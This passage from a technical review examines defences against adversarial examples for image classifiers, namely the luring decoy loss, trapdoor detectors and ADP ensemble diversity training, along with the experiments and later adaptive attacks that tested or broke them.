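Luring could therefore work in two ways. Changing the ranking can steer the attacker towards a class that has a low score in M, though the attacker can counter this with a different loss. P can also change T's gradients, so that a step that raises a class's score in T does little to raise that class's score in M. This is harder to counter because the attacker does not know M's gradients. The feature argument depends on the second effect, but the loss directly optimizes only for the first.

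Another doubt comes from Springer and colleagues, who argue that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If they are right, the features a perturbation can reverse are less separate from those it can't than the luring argument requires. A perturbation aimed at a non-robust feature in T may also disturb the pattern behind a more robust feature in M. This does not rule out luring, but a feature's robustness in M may give less protection than the first case in the list implies.

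### Do the decoy's gradients point elsewhere?

Whether P changes the gradients is something that one can measure. By the chain rule, the gradient of T's logit for class k is

gradient of t_k at x = J(x)ᵀ · (gradient of M's logit for k at P(x))

where J(x) is the Jacobian of P, a table of how strongly each output pixel of P responds to each input pixel, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. P thus affects the gradient through the altered picture at which M's gradient applies, and through the Jacobian, which can redirect that gradient to other pixels or reverse its sign. In the linear case above, the Jacobian leaves every gradient as it is.

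Any network in front of M is likely to change the gradients somewhat, so Bernhard and colleagues compare the luring decoy with three others:

| Decoy | How the defender trains it |
|---|---|
| Stack | Retrain P and M together as a single classifier, using ordinary cross-entropy |
| Auto | Train P separately as an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input |
| C_E | Train P so that T's probabilities match M's for every class |
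| Luring | Train P with the luring loss, keeping M frozen |

C_E is the most useful comparison because it is also meant to preserve M's answer, but its loss rewards preserving the ranking too. In the worked example, the cross-entropy between M's probabilities and T's is 0.45 for the old ranking and 1.20 for the new one. C_E training therefore favors the old ranking, unlike the luring loss, which favors the new one.

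One way to compare the gradients of T and M is by their signs. At a given pixel, the gradients of a class's logit in the two models have opposite signs if brightening that pixel raises the logit in one model and lowers it in the other.

Opposite signs matter because attacks such as FGSM use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises T's score for truck. To a first approximation, M's score for truck changes by

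epsilon × (A − O)

where A is the total size of M's gradient over the pixels where the signs agree, and O is the total over the pixels where they are opposite. Each opposite pixel cancels some of the attack's effect on M. If all the pixels had gradients of equal size and half of them had opposite signs, the effect would be zero.

Counting the pixels with opposite signs would measure this cancellation only roughly, because a count weights every pixel equally, while A and O depend mostly on the pixels with large gradients. The cosine between the two gradients would be a better measure because it gives large gradients more weight.

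Differences in perturbation size could also explain poor transfer. If T were easier to fool than the other decoys, an attack that stopped as soon as it succeeded would change the picture less, and a smaller change is less likely to fool M. Bernhard and colleagues therefore had good reason to compare distortions as well as gradients. Their accuracy figures for the decoys give this explanation little support on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, the strongest of their gradient attacks left the luring decoy with 11% accuracy and the other three with 1% to 4%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the decoy's logits, left the luring decoy with 0% and the others with 6% to 10%. The luring decoy was slightly harder to fool than the others with the gradient attack and slightly easier with SPSA. P was never meant to make T itself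 robust, and the figures confirm that it does not.

For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Bernhard and colleagues measure the l0 distortion, which is the number of pixels an attack changes, regardless of how much it changes each one. This suits the feature argument better than a limit on the size of each change, because it reflects how many pixels an attacker must change to reverse T's features.

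The paper also presents saliency maps, which are pictures of gradients that show where small changes to the input have the most effect. One map shows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a clean digit. Others show the gradients of P alone for three of the decoys, which isolates the Jacobian's part in the chain rule. These maps can show whether P makes the decoy sensitive to different strokes or to the background. But they illustrate the mechanism on selected MNIST digits, whose plain backgrounds may make them a poor guide to photographs.

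None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the ranking. The luring loss rewards a wider gap without limit, so P may alter images far more than it does under C_E training, and larger alterations could change the gradients regardless of class order. A better control would be a decoy trained with the same loss but with β chosen at random from the wrong classes, which would push a class down just as hard without always targeting M's runner-up. If this decoy's gradients differed from M's as much as the luring decoy's do, changing the runner-up's rank would not be what redirects the attacks.

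## How much transfer does the luring loss prevent, and against which attacker?

In Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, the luring loss prevented a great deal of transfer on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and much less on more varied images. All their figures are for an attacker who crafts adversarial examples on the decoy model T. An attacker who has another source model, or who can see M's outputs, doesn't need T and threatens the defence more than stronger attacks on T do.

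### Two ways to use a decoy

A defender can run both T and M on every input, accept the answer if they agree, and flag the input as a possible attack if they don't. This requires M to process each picture twice, before and after P alters it. It also raises a false alarm whenever P changes M's answer to a picture that no attacker has altered.

Alternatively, the defender can release T and keep M in a protected system. A company might install T on the devices it sells and run M on its own servers. An attacker who buys a device can test adversarial pictures on T for as long as they like before sending one to the server. The system doesn't compare the two models' outputs, so it is protected only if M classifies the picture correctly.

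Bernhard and colleagues use four measures:

- The **disagreement rate** is the share of the altered pictures that fool T to which M gives a different class from T.
- The **inefficient adversarial example rate** is the share of those same pictures that M classifies correctly.
- The **accuracy of M on transferred examples** is the share of all the altered pictures that M classifies correctly, including any that failed to fool T.
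- The **detection adversarial accuracy** is the share of all the altered pictures that M classifies correctly or on which M and T disagree. The rest are the pictures that get past the alarm, because both models make the same mistake.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs and 90 of them fool T. Of those 90, M classifies 54 correctly, makes a different mistake from T on 9, and makes the same mistake on 27. M also classifies the other 10 correctly. The disagreement rate is 63/90, or 70%, and the inefficient rate is 54/90, or 60%. M's accuracy is 64%, and the detection adversarial accuracy is 73%.

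M's accuracy is the relevant measure for a company that releases T and hides M, while a company that runs both models can also benefit from the nine pictures on which M is wrong in a different way from T. If the attack fools T every time, M's accuracy equals the inefficient rate, and the detection adversarial accuracy equals the disagreement rate. These equalities are useful because Bernhard and colleagues show the two rates for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 only as curves, but give the two accuracies as numbers.

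### What the other decoys rule out

The three comparison decoys, Stack, Auto and C_E, each rule out a different explanation for M's resistance to transferred examples.

Stack is an ordinary classifier of T's size and shape, used to test how well adversarial examples from such a model transfer to M. If M resisted examples from Stack as well as it resists those from the luring decoy, the difference in architecture would be enough to explain the resistance.

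Auto, whose P only reproduces its input, tests whether adding some extra layers is enough to disrupt an attack.

C_E is the closest comparison, because its P is also trained to preserve M's answers but not to push down the runner-up class. The gap between C_E and the luring decoy is therefore the best available estimate of what the luring loss adds, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the new ranking.

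### House numbers

Bernhard and colleagues attacked each decoy in several ways and then gave the altered pictures to M. Two of these attacks, SPSA and ECO, use only the scores that T returns. "MIM-W" denotes the best result from several gradient attacks tuned for transfer. An attacker who can only query T could not run those gradient attacks, but Bernhard and colleagues included them as a stricter test because they anticipated better gradient-free attacks.

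The table gives M's percentage accuracy on the transferred examples. The budgets of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08 let each pixel change by up to about 8, 15 and 20 of its 255 levels.

| Attack | Budget | Stack | Auto | C_E | Luring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.03 | 54 | 37 | 67 | 96 |
| SPSA | 0.06 | 21 | 10 | 37 | 96 |
| SPSA | 0.08 | 13 | 6 | 23 | 94 |
| ECO | 0.03 | 42 | 48 | 66 | 97 |
| ECO | 0.06 | 11 | 9 | 35 | 86 |
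| ECO | 0.08 | 3 | 9 | 29 | 84 |
| MIM-W | 0.03 | 32 | 20 | 41 | 81 |
| MIM-W | 0.06 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 58 |
| MIM-W | 0.08 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 48 |

The luring decoy protects M best in every row, usually by a wide margin. Against MIM-W at the largest budget, M keeps 48% accuracy with the luring decoy and at most 6% with the others. Auto gives the least protection in seven of the nine rows, as expected if its P hardly changes the image. The most important comparison is with C_E, whose P is trained to preserve M's answers. The luring decoy improves on it by 29 to 71 percentage points, so the luring loss clearly adds protection beyond what that training provides.

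The protection also depends heavily on the attack. At a budget of 0.08, M's accuracy is 94% under SPSA but 48% under MIM-W. SPSA searches for any change that fools T, without favoring changes that would also fool M, so its failure on M is fairly weak evidence of protection. MIM-W doesn't set an upper limit on transfer either. In the ImageNet tests of Wang, Ge and colleagues, the later attack GRA transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 85% of the time, compared with 58% for a momentum attack. If GRA had a similar advantage here, M's accuracy would fall below 48%.

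A high disagreement rate can hide the fact that M is still wrong, but this is a minor problem on SVHN. MIM-W at 0.08 reduces the accuracy of all four decoys to zero, so M's accuracy and the detection adversarial accuracy together give the full breakdown of M's answers, again in per cent:

| Decoy | M correct | M makes a different mistake | M makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 3 | 3 | 94 |
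| Auto | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| C_E | 6 | 7 | 87 |
| Luring | 48 | 19 | 33 |

With the luring decoy, M disagrees with T on 67% of the pictures and is right on 48%, so M is right in most of the cases where they disagree. Luring also changes M's remaining errors, about 37% of which differ from the decoy's, compared with 7% for C_E. Both effects help a system that can refuse pictures on which M and T disagree, but that system would still let through a third of the examples, even when the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection.

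### Photographs of objects

The gain shrinks on harder data. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* reports that on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, M keeps 30% accuracy with the luring decoy and 24% with Stack against the strongest transfer attacks. The ImageNet tests used MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, and compared luring only with C_E. The table shows M's accuracy under MIM-W, in per cent.

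| Data set | Budget | Comparison decoy | Luring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.03 (about 8/255) | 41 (C_E) | 81 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 (about 8/255) | 24 (Stack) | 30 | 6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 23 (C_E) | 40 | 17 |
| ImageNet | 5/255 | 15 (C_E) | 28 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 6/255 | 8 (C_E) | 18 | 10 |

At the same budget, the gain falls from 40 points on house numbers to 6 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet gains look better, but they were measured at smaller budgets and shrink with each increase. Many studies of transfer on ImageNet allow 16/255. Bernhard and colleagues stopped at 6/255, where M was already wrong on 82% of the altered pictures, too many for a defender to rely on it.

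The detection scheme helps somewhat. On ImageNet at 4/255, M classifies 40% of the pictures correctly and makes a different mistake from T on another 15%, so M's correct answers and the alarm together handle 55%. For C_E, the figures are 23% and 12%, for a total of 35%. Of luring's 20-point advantage, 17 points come from M being right more often and 3 from M making different mistakes from T more often.

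The gain may shrink because the luring loss is harder to satisfy on some images than on others. To lower M's score for dog while keeping cat first, P must change the picture in ways that separate the two classes, and this may be harder with photographs of animals than with printed digits. Demoting only one class should also matter less when there are many close alternatives, but this can't explain the drop from SVHN to CIFAR-10, since both have ten classes. Transfer was also somewhat easier on CIFAR-10 even without a lure, since Stack left M with 32% accuracy on SVHN and 24% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. No published experiment separates these explanations.

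### Adding adversarial training

Bernhard and colleagues describe luring as compatible with defences against white-box attacks, because P can be placed in front of any trained classifier. They tested this with an adversarially trained M, but they don't report results for the same M with an ordinary P, such as one trained with the C_E loss. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the combined protection comes from luring.

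The luring loss could prevent very little transfer. *RobustBlack* reports that the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target used a defence from 2020, and concludes that simple adversarial training stops most current transfer attacks. If the attacks on luring behaved the same way, an adversarially trained M would resist nearly all of the transferred examples regardless of which decoy was used, or whether one was used at all.

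The theory behind luring also gives a reason to doubt that its benefits would add to those of adversarial training. Luring is supposed to work by making the attacker reverse non-robust features of T that don't matter to M. Adversarial training makes M rely less on non-robust features, so luring has fewer of them to exploit. The two could still complement each other, for example at budgets larger than those used in adversarial training, but showing this would require the missing comparison.

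### Trapdoors

Like luring, the defence in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) is meant to misdirect attackers, but it does so by building a weakness into the classifier itself. For each class they want to protect, defenders choose a small pattern of pixels, add it to some of the training pictures, and label those pictures with that class. The network learns the pattern as a shortcut to the class. An attacker who follows the gradient towards the class will tend to find this "trapdoor" before any natural weakness.

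The defender can then recognise the attack. Pictures containing the trapdoor produce a characteristic response in the neurons of one of the network's inner layers, and the average of these responses is the trapdoor's signature. A detector measures the cosine similarity between this signature and the layer's response to each new input, and flags the input if the similarity is too high. With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples from six standard attacks on four data sets, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

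*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* compares luring with trapdoors on CIFAR-10, and trapdoors do better. Trapdoors are also designed to resist a stronger attacker, who can see all of the protected model's weights but not the detector or the training data. Luring fails immediately against anyone who has M's weights.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether an attacker can avoid a trapdoor by using a clean source model. Examples crafted on a clean model needn't resemble the trapdoor, so the detector may miss them. When Shan and colleagues removed the trapdoor from a traffic-sign classifier and crafted examples on the cleaned model, the detector caught only about 7% of them. They argue that this is harmless because such examples don't transfer back to the trapdoored model. In their tests, at most 3% of the examples crafted on a clean model fooled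 the trapdoored one. But Bernhard and colleagues report high transfer from clean to trapdoored models.

The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of success. Shan and colleagues count only targeted transfer, which is often low between undefended models too. Liu and colleagues found a targeted transfer rate of at most 4% on ImageNet when they crafted the examples on a single network. In the CIFAR-10 counts from Waseda and colleagues, about 9% of the targeted examples that fooled ResNet-18 led VGG-16 to the same wrong class. A rate of 3% is therefore weak evidence that the trapdoor has destroyed transfer, and it doesn't show whether the protected model still gave the right answer.

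Later attacks were more effective. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the basic version in about two and a half hours. He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random clean picture. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Carlini reduced it to 0.46 with a single loss that combined fooling the classifier and avoiding the signature. He then reduced it to 0.02 by alternating between the two aims, working on the signature whenever the picture already fooled the classifier and on the classifier whenever it didn't.

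Keeping the signature secret doesn't help much. If ordinary adversarial examples resemble the trapdoor, as the defence assumes, an attacker can craft many of them and average the network's responses to get a good estimate of the signature.

Shan and colleagues accept that these attacks break the basic version, so they made the detector compare a random subset of neurons, which the defender can change at any time. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the detector used all the neurons and about 40% when it used a random 5%.

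In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) refined the alternating attack by removing from each gradient the part that points along the other, so that each step towards one aim leaves the other roughly unchanged. They describe the defence they attacked as including the random choice of neurons. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.01 and with the detector set to a false alarm rate of 5%, 100% of targeted attacks succeeded, up from the 2% originally reported. Even when they let the detector reject half of all clean pictures, 93% of the attacks succeeded.

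These attacks need the protected model's gradients, so they don't show that luring fails in its own, more restricted setting. But they suggest that success against attackers who are unaware of a defence is weak evidence of its strength. On CIFAR-10, luring performed worse than a defence that attackers later defeated completely, and no one has yet tested luring against attacks of this kind.

### Attackers who go around the decoy

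The luring threat model gives the attacker unlimited use of T but no access to M. This boundary is hard to maintain because T consists of P followed by M. Anyone who obtains T's weights also has M's, and can discard P and run PGD on M directly. The company can therefore release T only through an online service or on a device that hides the weights. If someone extracts the weights from one such device, the protected copy of M on the company's servers is exposed as well. Bernhard and colleagues do not extend luring to attackers with more access, leaving that for future work.

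An attacker can also use M's outputs to fool it. Someone who sends a picture to the protected system can often see what it does, such as whether a filter removes the picture or a gate opens, so each picture sent is effectively a label-only query to M. The attacker can start from a photograph of a truck and blend it step by step into a photograph of a cat, backing up whenever M stops classifying it as a truck. The result looks almost like the cat, but M still classifies it as a truck. This procedure never uses T, so luring can't interfere with it. The defender can limit the number of queries, but that would protect any model equally well.

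Running both models makes this search harder, because a picture must now get the same wrong answer from M and T to be accepted. The search is still possible, since the attacker can see which pictures the system accepts. Waseda and colleagues showed that it is quite feasible for an attacker who has the gradients of two models to fool both in a coordinated way. An attacker on the luring defence would lack M's gradients, but could substitute another classifier for M and look for examples that fool both the substitute and T.

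The most serious problem may be an attacker who trains their own source model. A classifier trained on public pictures has no P in front of it, so its gradients don't contain the lure. Demontis and colleagues showed that an attacker can train such a model with little data and no queries to the target, at least on simple problems.

The SVHN results give a rough idea of how well an attack that ignores the decoy would work against M. Stack is an ordinary classifier with no lure, so an attacker could train something similar. MIM-W examples from Stack left M with 32% accuracy at a budget of 0.03 and 3% at 0.08, while those from the luring decoy left it with 81% and 48%. An informed attacker would therefore do much better to ignore the decoy. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because Stack shares most of M's architecture and an outsider's model might differ more. But they were measured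 on the M that luring is supposed to protect, and the method does not make M itself more robust. On CIFAR-10, ignoring the decoy would hardly matter, since even an attacker who uses it reduces M's accuracy to 30%.

An attacker can also use T to train a substitute for M. T is supposed to give the same answers as M on unaltered pictures, so the attacker can collect unlabelled photographs, have T label them, and train a new classifier on the labels, which reflect what M has learned but not T's altered ranking. However, when Shan and colleagues built a copy of a trapdoored model from its answers to synthetic queries, the copy inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples crafted on it. They attribute this to queries near the classification boundary. A copy of T might inherit the lure in the same way, but this seems less likely if the attacker queries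 only ordinary photographs, on which T and M nearly always agree.

The altered ranking may reveal M's runner-up, because the luring loss pushes that class down, often to last place in T. In the earlier worked example, T ranks cat first, truck second and dog last. An attacker who knows how luring works can guess from this that dog is M's runner-up, and aim for dog instead of truck.

This hint may help little if the attacker crafts the examples on T, because P may have changed the gradients so that raising T's score for dog barely changes M's. It is more useful if they use their own source model, since Gao and colleagues found that targeted attacks transfer far more often when aimed at the runner-up. But an ordinary source model would probably rank dog second anyway, so the attacker might learn little new. The hint would matter most for unusual pictures, on which models often disagree about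 the runner-up. Checking how often T's last class is M's runner-up would be easy because it requires no attack.

*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* responds that an attacker who knew about the lure would need a prohibitive effort to undo its effect, but it doesn't test this. The claim is plausible for an attacker who tries to reconstruct P from T's outputs, but most of the attacks above don't require undoing the lure's effect. A label-only search doesn't use T, and a separately trained source model has no lure to remove. An attacker can also keep using T and switch to a loss that ignores the ranking, such as relative cross-entropy, which the published tests don't include.

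No independent group appears to have replicated the luring experiments or published an attack designed to defeat the method. The evidence for the method therefore comes from a single team, which tested only attackers who responded to the decoy as intended.

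## Can an ensemble be trained to rank the wrong classes differently?

The luring loss protects one hidden model with a decoy, while an ensemble applies a similar idea to several models that all contribute to the answer, usually by averaging their class probabilities. If an adversarial example fools one member but does not transfer to the others, the true class may still have the highest average probability. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which trains the members to agree on the true class but spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes. They tested it against attackers with white-box access to every member because the method doesn't depend on secrecy.

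Researchers had tried to make ensembles diverse long before ADP, usually by encouraging the members to make errors on different pictures. This suits weak classifiers, whose errors partly cancel out. But deep networks make few errors on their training pictures, so they could only become more diverse in this way by becoming less accurate. ADP avoids this conflict by comparing only the members' scores for the wrong classes.

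### Measuring diversity

For an ensemble with K members and L classes, Pang and colleagues calculate the diversity on each training picture in four steps:

1. Take each member's probabilities and remove the one for the true class, leaving L − 1 wrong-class scores.
2. Divide these scores by their Euclidean length, so that each member has a vector of length 1.
3. Build the Gram matrix, a K-by-K table that holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.
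4. Take the determinant of this matrix.

The result is the squared volume of a box whose edges are the K vectors. It equals 1 if all the edges are at right angles and 0 if the box is flat. For two members whose vectors have cosine c, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and c in the other two places, so

diversity = 1 − c²

Suppose two ensemble members classify a photograph of a cat, and both assign a probability of 0.90 to cat and divide the remaining 0.10 among dog, fox and truck. The table shows four possible divisions.

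| Member 1: dog, fox, truck | Member 2: dog, fox, truck | Cosine | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.09, 0.005, 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.09, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.005, 0.09, 0.005 | 0.113 | 0.987 |
| 0.035, 0.033, 0.032 | 0.032, 0.033, 0.035 | 0.997 | 0.005 |
| 0.098, 0.0011, 0.0009 | 0.036, 0.033, 0.031 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the dot product of the raw scores is 0.000925 and each vector's squared length is 0.00815, so the cosine is 0.000925 / 0.00815 = 0.113.

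The last two rows show that diversity is only loosely related to ranking. In the third row, the members rank the wrong classes in opposite orders, but diversity is almost zero because the scores are nearly equal. In the fourth row, the orders match, but diversity is 0.60 because member 1 concentrates its wrong-class probability on dog and member 2 does not. ADP therefore changes how much probability each wrong class gets, which often changes their order as a side effect.

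Probabilities can't be negative, so the dot product of two members' scores is zero only if every wrong class has a score of zero in at least one of them. Full diversity therefore requires that each wrong class get a non-zero probability from at most one member.

This also limits the size of the ensemble. At most L − 1 vectors of L − 1 numbers can be linearly independent, so any larger ensemble has a diversity of zero. With ten classes, the ensemble can have at most nine members, and the method can't work on problems with two classes.

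### The training loss

ADP adds two terms to ordinary training. One is the logarithm of the diversity. The other is the Shannon entropy of the averaged prediction, −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the ensemble's average probability for class i. Entropy is zero if the ensemble is certain of one class and highest if it gives every class the same probability. The regulariser for one picture is

ADP = α · entropy + β · log(diversity)

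where α and β are numbers that the defender chooses. The training loss is the sum of the members' cross-entropies minus this regulariser, so minimising the loss pushes both terms up. The logarithm heavily penalises members that are nearly identical. It is −0.013 for the second row of the table, about −5 for the third, and minus infinity for the first.

Training then works as follows:

1. Give the K networks different random starting weights.
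2. Run the same batch of labelled pictures through all of them.
3. Calculate the loss for each picture and take the average.
4. Adjust every member's weights to lower this shared loss.
5. Freeze each member when it converges, and continue until all of them have.

The members affect one another only through the regulariser, so with α and β at zero, this procedure is equivalent to training each network separately. Pang and colleagues produced the ordinary ensembles for their comparisons this way.

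They report that ADP adds little to the training time. With five members, each pass through the data took 227 seconds, up from 204. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a rival ensemble method, reports a larger increase in its own set-up, where ADP raised the time for a complete training run with three members from one hour to two.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more familiar measure of disagreement, would have been harder to use. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Because it includes the true class, a member could raise it by becoming confident in a wrong answer. Pang and colleagues warn of this problem and prove that a loss with this term has no optimum at which every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

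### The ideal ensemble

Pang and colleagues also derive the outputs that minimise the ADP loss on a single training image, assuming the networks can produce any probabilities.

Their Theorem 1 covers training without the entropy term, when α is zero. The optimum is then "one-hot", meaning every member gives the true class a probability of 1, as it would without a regulariser. This happens because step 2 of the diversity calculation removes the size of the wrong-class scores. Dividing all the scores in the table's second row by 100,000 would leave the diversity at 0.987 and raise the probability of cat to 0.999999. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class, and diversity only on the proportions among the others, so training can improve both.

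The diversity is undefined when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, because the wrong classes' scores are then all zero, so the theorem describes a limit that training can approach. Near that limit, the members' preferences among the wrong classes would matter much less. In member 1, dog's logit would still lead fox's by 2.9 points, but cat's lead over dog would grow from 2.3 points to about 14.

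Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, with the entropy term but no diversity term. At the optimum, every member gives the true class the same probability, q, and the ensemble's average divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. The value of q satisfies

1/q = (α/K) · log(q(L − 1) / (1 − q))

This resembles label smoothing, which trains a network towards a probability such as 0.9 for the true class instead of 1. Pang and colleagues used α = 2 and three members in their main experiments. Solving the equation for ten classes gives q ≈ 0.59, so the ideal ensemble is far less confident than an ordinary one.

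Theorem 2 fixes only the average of the wrong-class scores. Each member can still score some wrong classes higher than others, and the diversity term makes use of this. According to a corollary, if K divides L − 1, each member takes a separate, equal share of the wrong classes, splits its remaining probability equally among them, and gives the other wrong classes zero. With three members and ten classes, each member gives about 0.14 to each of three wrong classes and zero to the other six. When the members' outputs are averaged, all nine wrong classes tie at about 0.046, so the ensemble doesn't rank any wrong class above another.

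The division can change from picture to picture, which is why the method is called "adaptive". A member might favour car, frog and ship for one photograph of a dog, and plane, truck and cat for another.

An example shows how this might stop an attack. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that member 1, which favours dog, gives dog 0.90 and cat 0.05. If the alteration doesn't affect members 2 and 3, they still give cat 0.59 and dog 0. The averages are then 0.41 for cat and 0.30 for dog, so the ensemble classifies the photograph correctly. But if the alteration also lowers cat to 0.40 in members 2 and 3, the averages become 0.28 for cat and 0.30 for dog, and the ensemble is wrong even though two of its three members still rank cat first.

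### The first results

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. The table gives the ensembles' accuracy, in per cent, under a ten-step white-box PGD attack. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data set | Budget | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 50.7 | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 6.3 | 36.2 | 41.0 |
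| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 26.6 | not tested | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 11.7 | not tested | 18.3 |

ADP appears to help considerably on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but most of the gain comes from the entropy term. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, the entropy term alone adds about 20 points, and the diversity term adds 5 more. Some of those 20 points may still come from wrong-class diversity, since Pang and colleagues found that the entropy term made the members much more diverse even without the diversity term. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of lower confidence.

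The gains on CIFAR-100 are only 6 to 7 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that when there are many classes, the wrong-class scores become too small for training to handle well. They propose raising the softmax temperature during training, which would enlarge those scores, but leave this for future work.

The gain was smaller with five members. On CIFAR-10, ADP raised their accuracy under PGD at 0.01 from 37.4% to 44.2%, a gain of 7 points compared with 25 for three members. The main difference was that the ordinary ensemble did much better with five members than with three. The corollary also doesn't apply exactly to five members, because the nine wrong classes can't be divided evenly among them.

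"Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity" measures transfer directly by crafting PGD and momentum examples on each member of a CIFAR-10 ensemble and testing them on the other members. It reports that ADP significantly reduced both untargeted and targeted transfer at a perturbation budget of 0.05. It gives no such comparison for MNIST or CIFAR-100, so the results on those data sets show only that the ensemble as a whole withstood ten-step attacks better.

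### What happened under stronger attacks

A ten-step attack is weak, and the small step size made this one weaker. Each step changed a pixel by a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel that started at its original value could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. One warning sign was that ADP seemed to outperform a strong adversarially trained model, which they considered unlikely. ADP's lead in the published figures was small. Under iterative FGSM with a budget of 0.02, ADP had 31.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained ensemble had 27.8%.

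They attacked the CIFAR-10 ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released, with its original weights, and strengthened the attack in stages at a perturbation budget of 0.01.

| Change to the attack | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ten-step PGD | 48% |
| Make each step three times as large | 26% |
| Increase to 50 steps | 20% |
| Increase to 250 steps | 10% |
| Repeat three times for each picture | 7% |
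| Add the Brendel–Bethge attack | 5% |
| Repeat that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It succeeded on the pictures where PGD had failed. But PGD alone, with nothing specific to ADP, had already reduced accuracy to 7%. The attackers needed no special loss or knowledge of how the members divided the wrong classes.

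Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, object that the Brendel–Bethge test was unfair because its starting pictures had a budget of 0.15, far beyond what ADP was meant to resist. They found that those pictures alone reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The objection is not convincing, because the attack uses the large alteration only as a starting point, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues evaluated the defence at 0.01. The objection also does not apply to the 7% figure from PGD.

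Yang and colleagues trained their own ADP ensembles, attacked them with 50-step PGD, and reached a similar conclusion. They also tested transfer attacks, using three other ensembles as source models. In that test, they counted a picture as correct only if the target ensemble correctly classified all 30 altered versions of it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10.

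| Attack | Budget | Ordinary ensemble | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| White-box | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Transfer from ordinary ensembles | 0.01 | 9.6 | 20.9 |
| Transfer from ordinary ensembles | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transfer from ADP ensembles | 0.01 | not tested | 34.7 |
| Transfer from ADP ensembles | 0.02 | not tested | 6.5 |

ADP did slightly better than ordinary training at the smallest budget, but both failed almost completely at a budget of 0.02, which is about 5 of a pixel's 255 levels. Adding members did not help against transferred examples. At a budget of 0.01, ADP's accuracy was 20.9% with three members and 21.2% with eight.

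The last two rows are more surprising. Yang and colleagues expected an attacker who copied the defence to be more dangerous, and this was true for their own method. For ADP, however, adversarial examples made on the copy transferred less well than those made on an ordinary ensemble. Training on wrong-class scores may have made ADP models poor sources of transferable examples, as the luring loss did for its decoy. This gives little protection, because an attacker can train an ordinary model instead.

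Yang and colleagues found that an eight-member ADP ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under the white-box attack at 0.02, but only 0.4% under the transfer attack. The white-box figure should be no higher, because a white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can. Yang and colleagues suspect obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence makes gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to expect this from the loss itself, and the effect may be confined to larger ensembles.

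### How much still transfers

Yang and colleagues also repeated the transfer test between members. They chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that every member classified correctly, attacked each member using 50 steps of PGD from five starting points, and tested the resulting images on the other members. At a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred between ADP members, compared with 3% to 6% in their own ensemble, which trains members to resist one another's non-robust features.

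An ensemble offers little protection when attacks transfer between its members 60% to 70% of the time. Suppose an attack fools one of three members and has an independent 65% chance of fooling each of the others. Both of the others would be right only about 12% of the time. If the transfer rate were 5%, both would be right about 90% of the time.

This seems to contradict the large reduction that Pang and colleagues reported, but the two tests used attacks of different strength. Pang and colleagues allowed larger perturbations but used the same small number of steps that had inflated their white-box results. An attack that barely fools its source model is also less likely to fool another. The later measurement is more trustworthy, though it comes from a team with a competing method.

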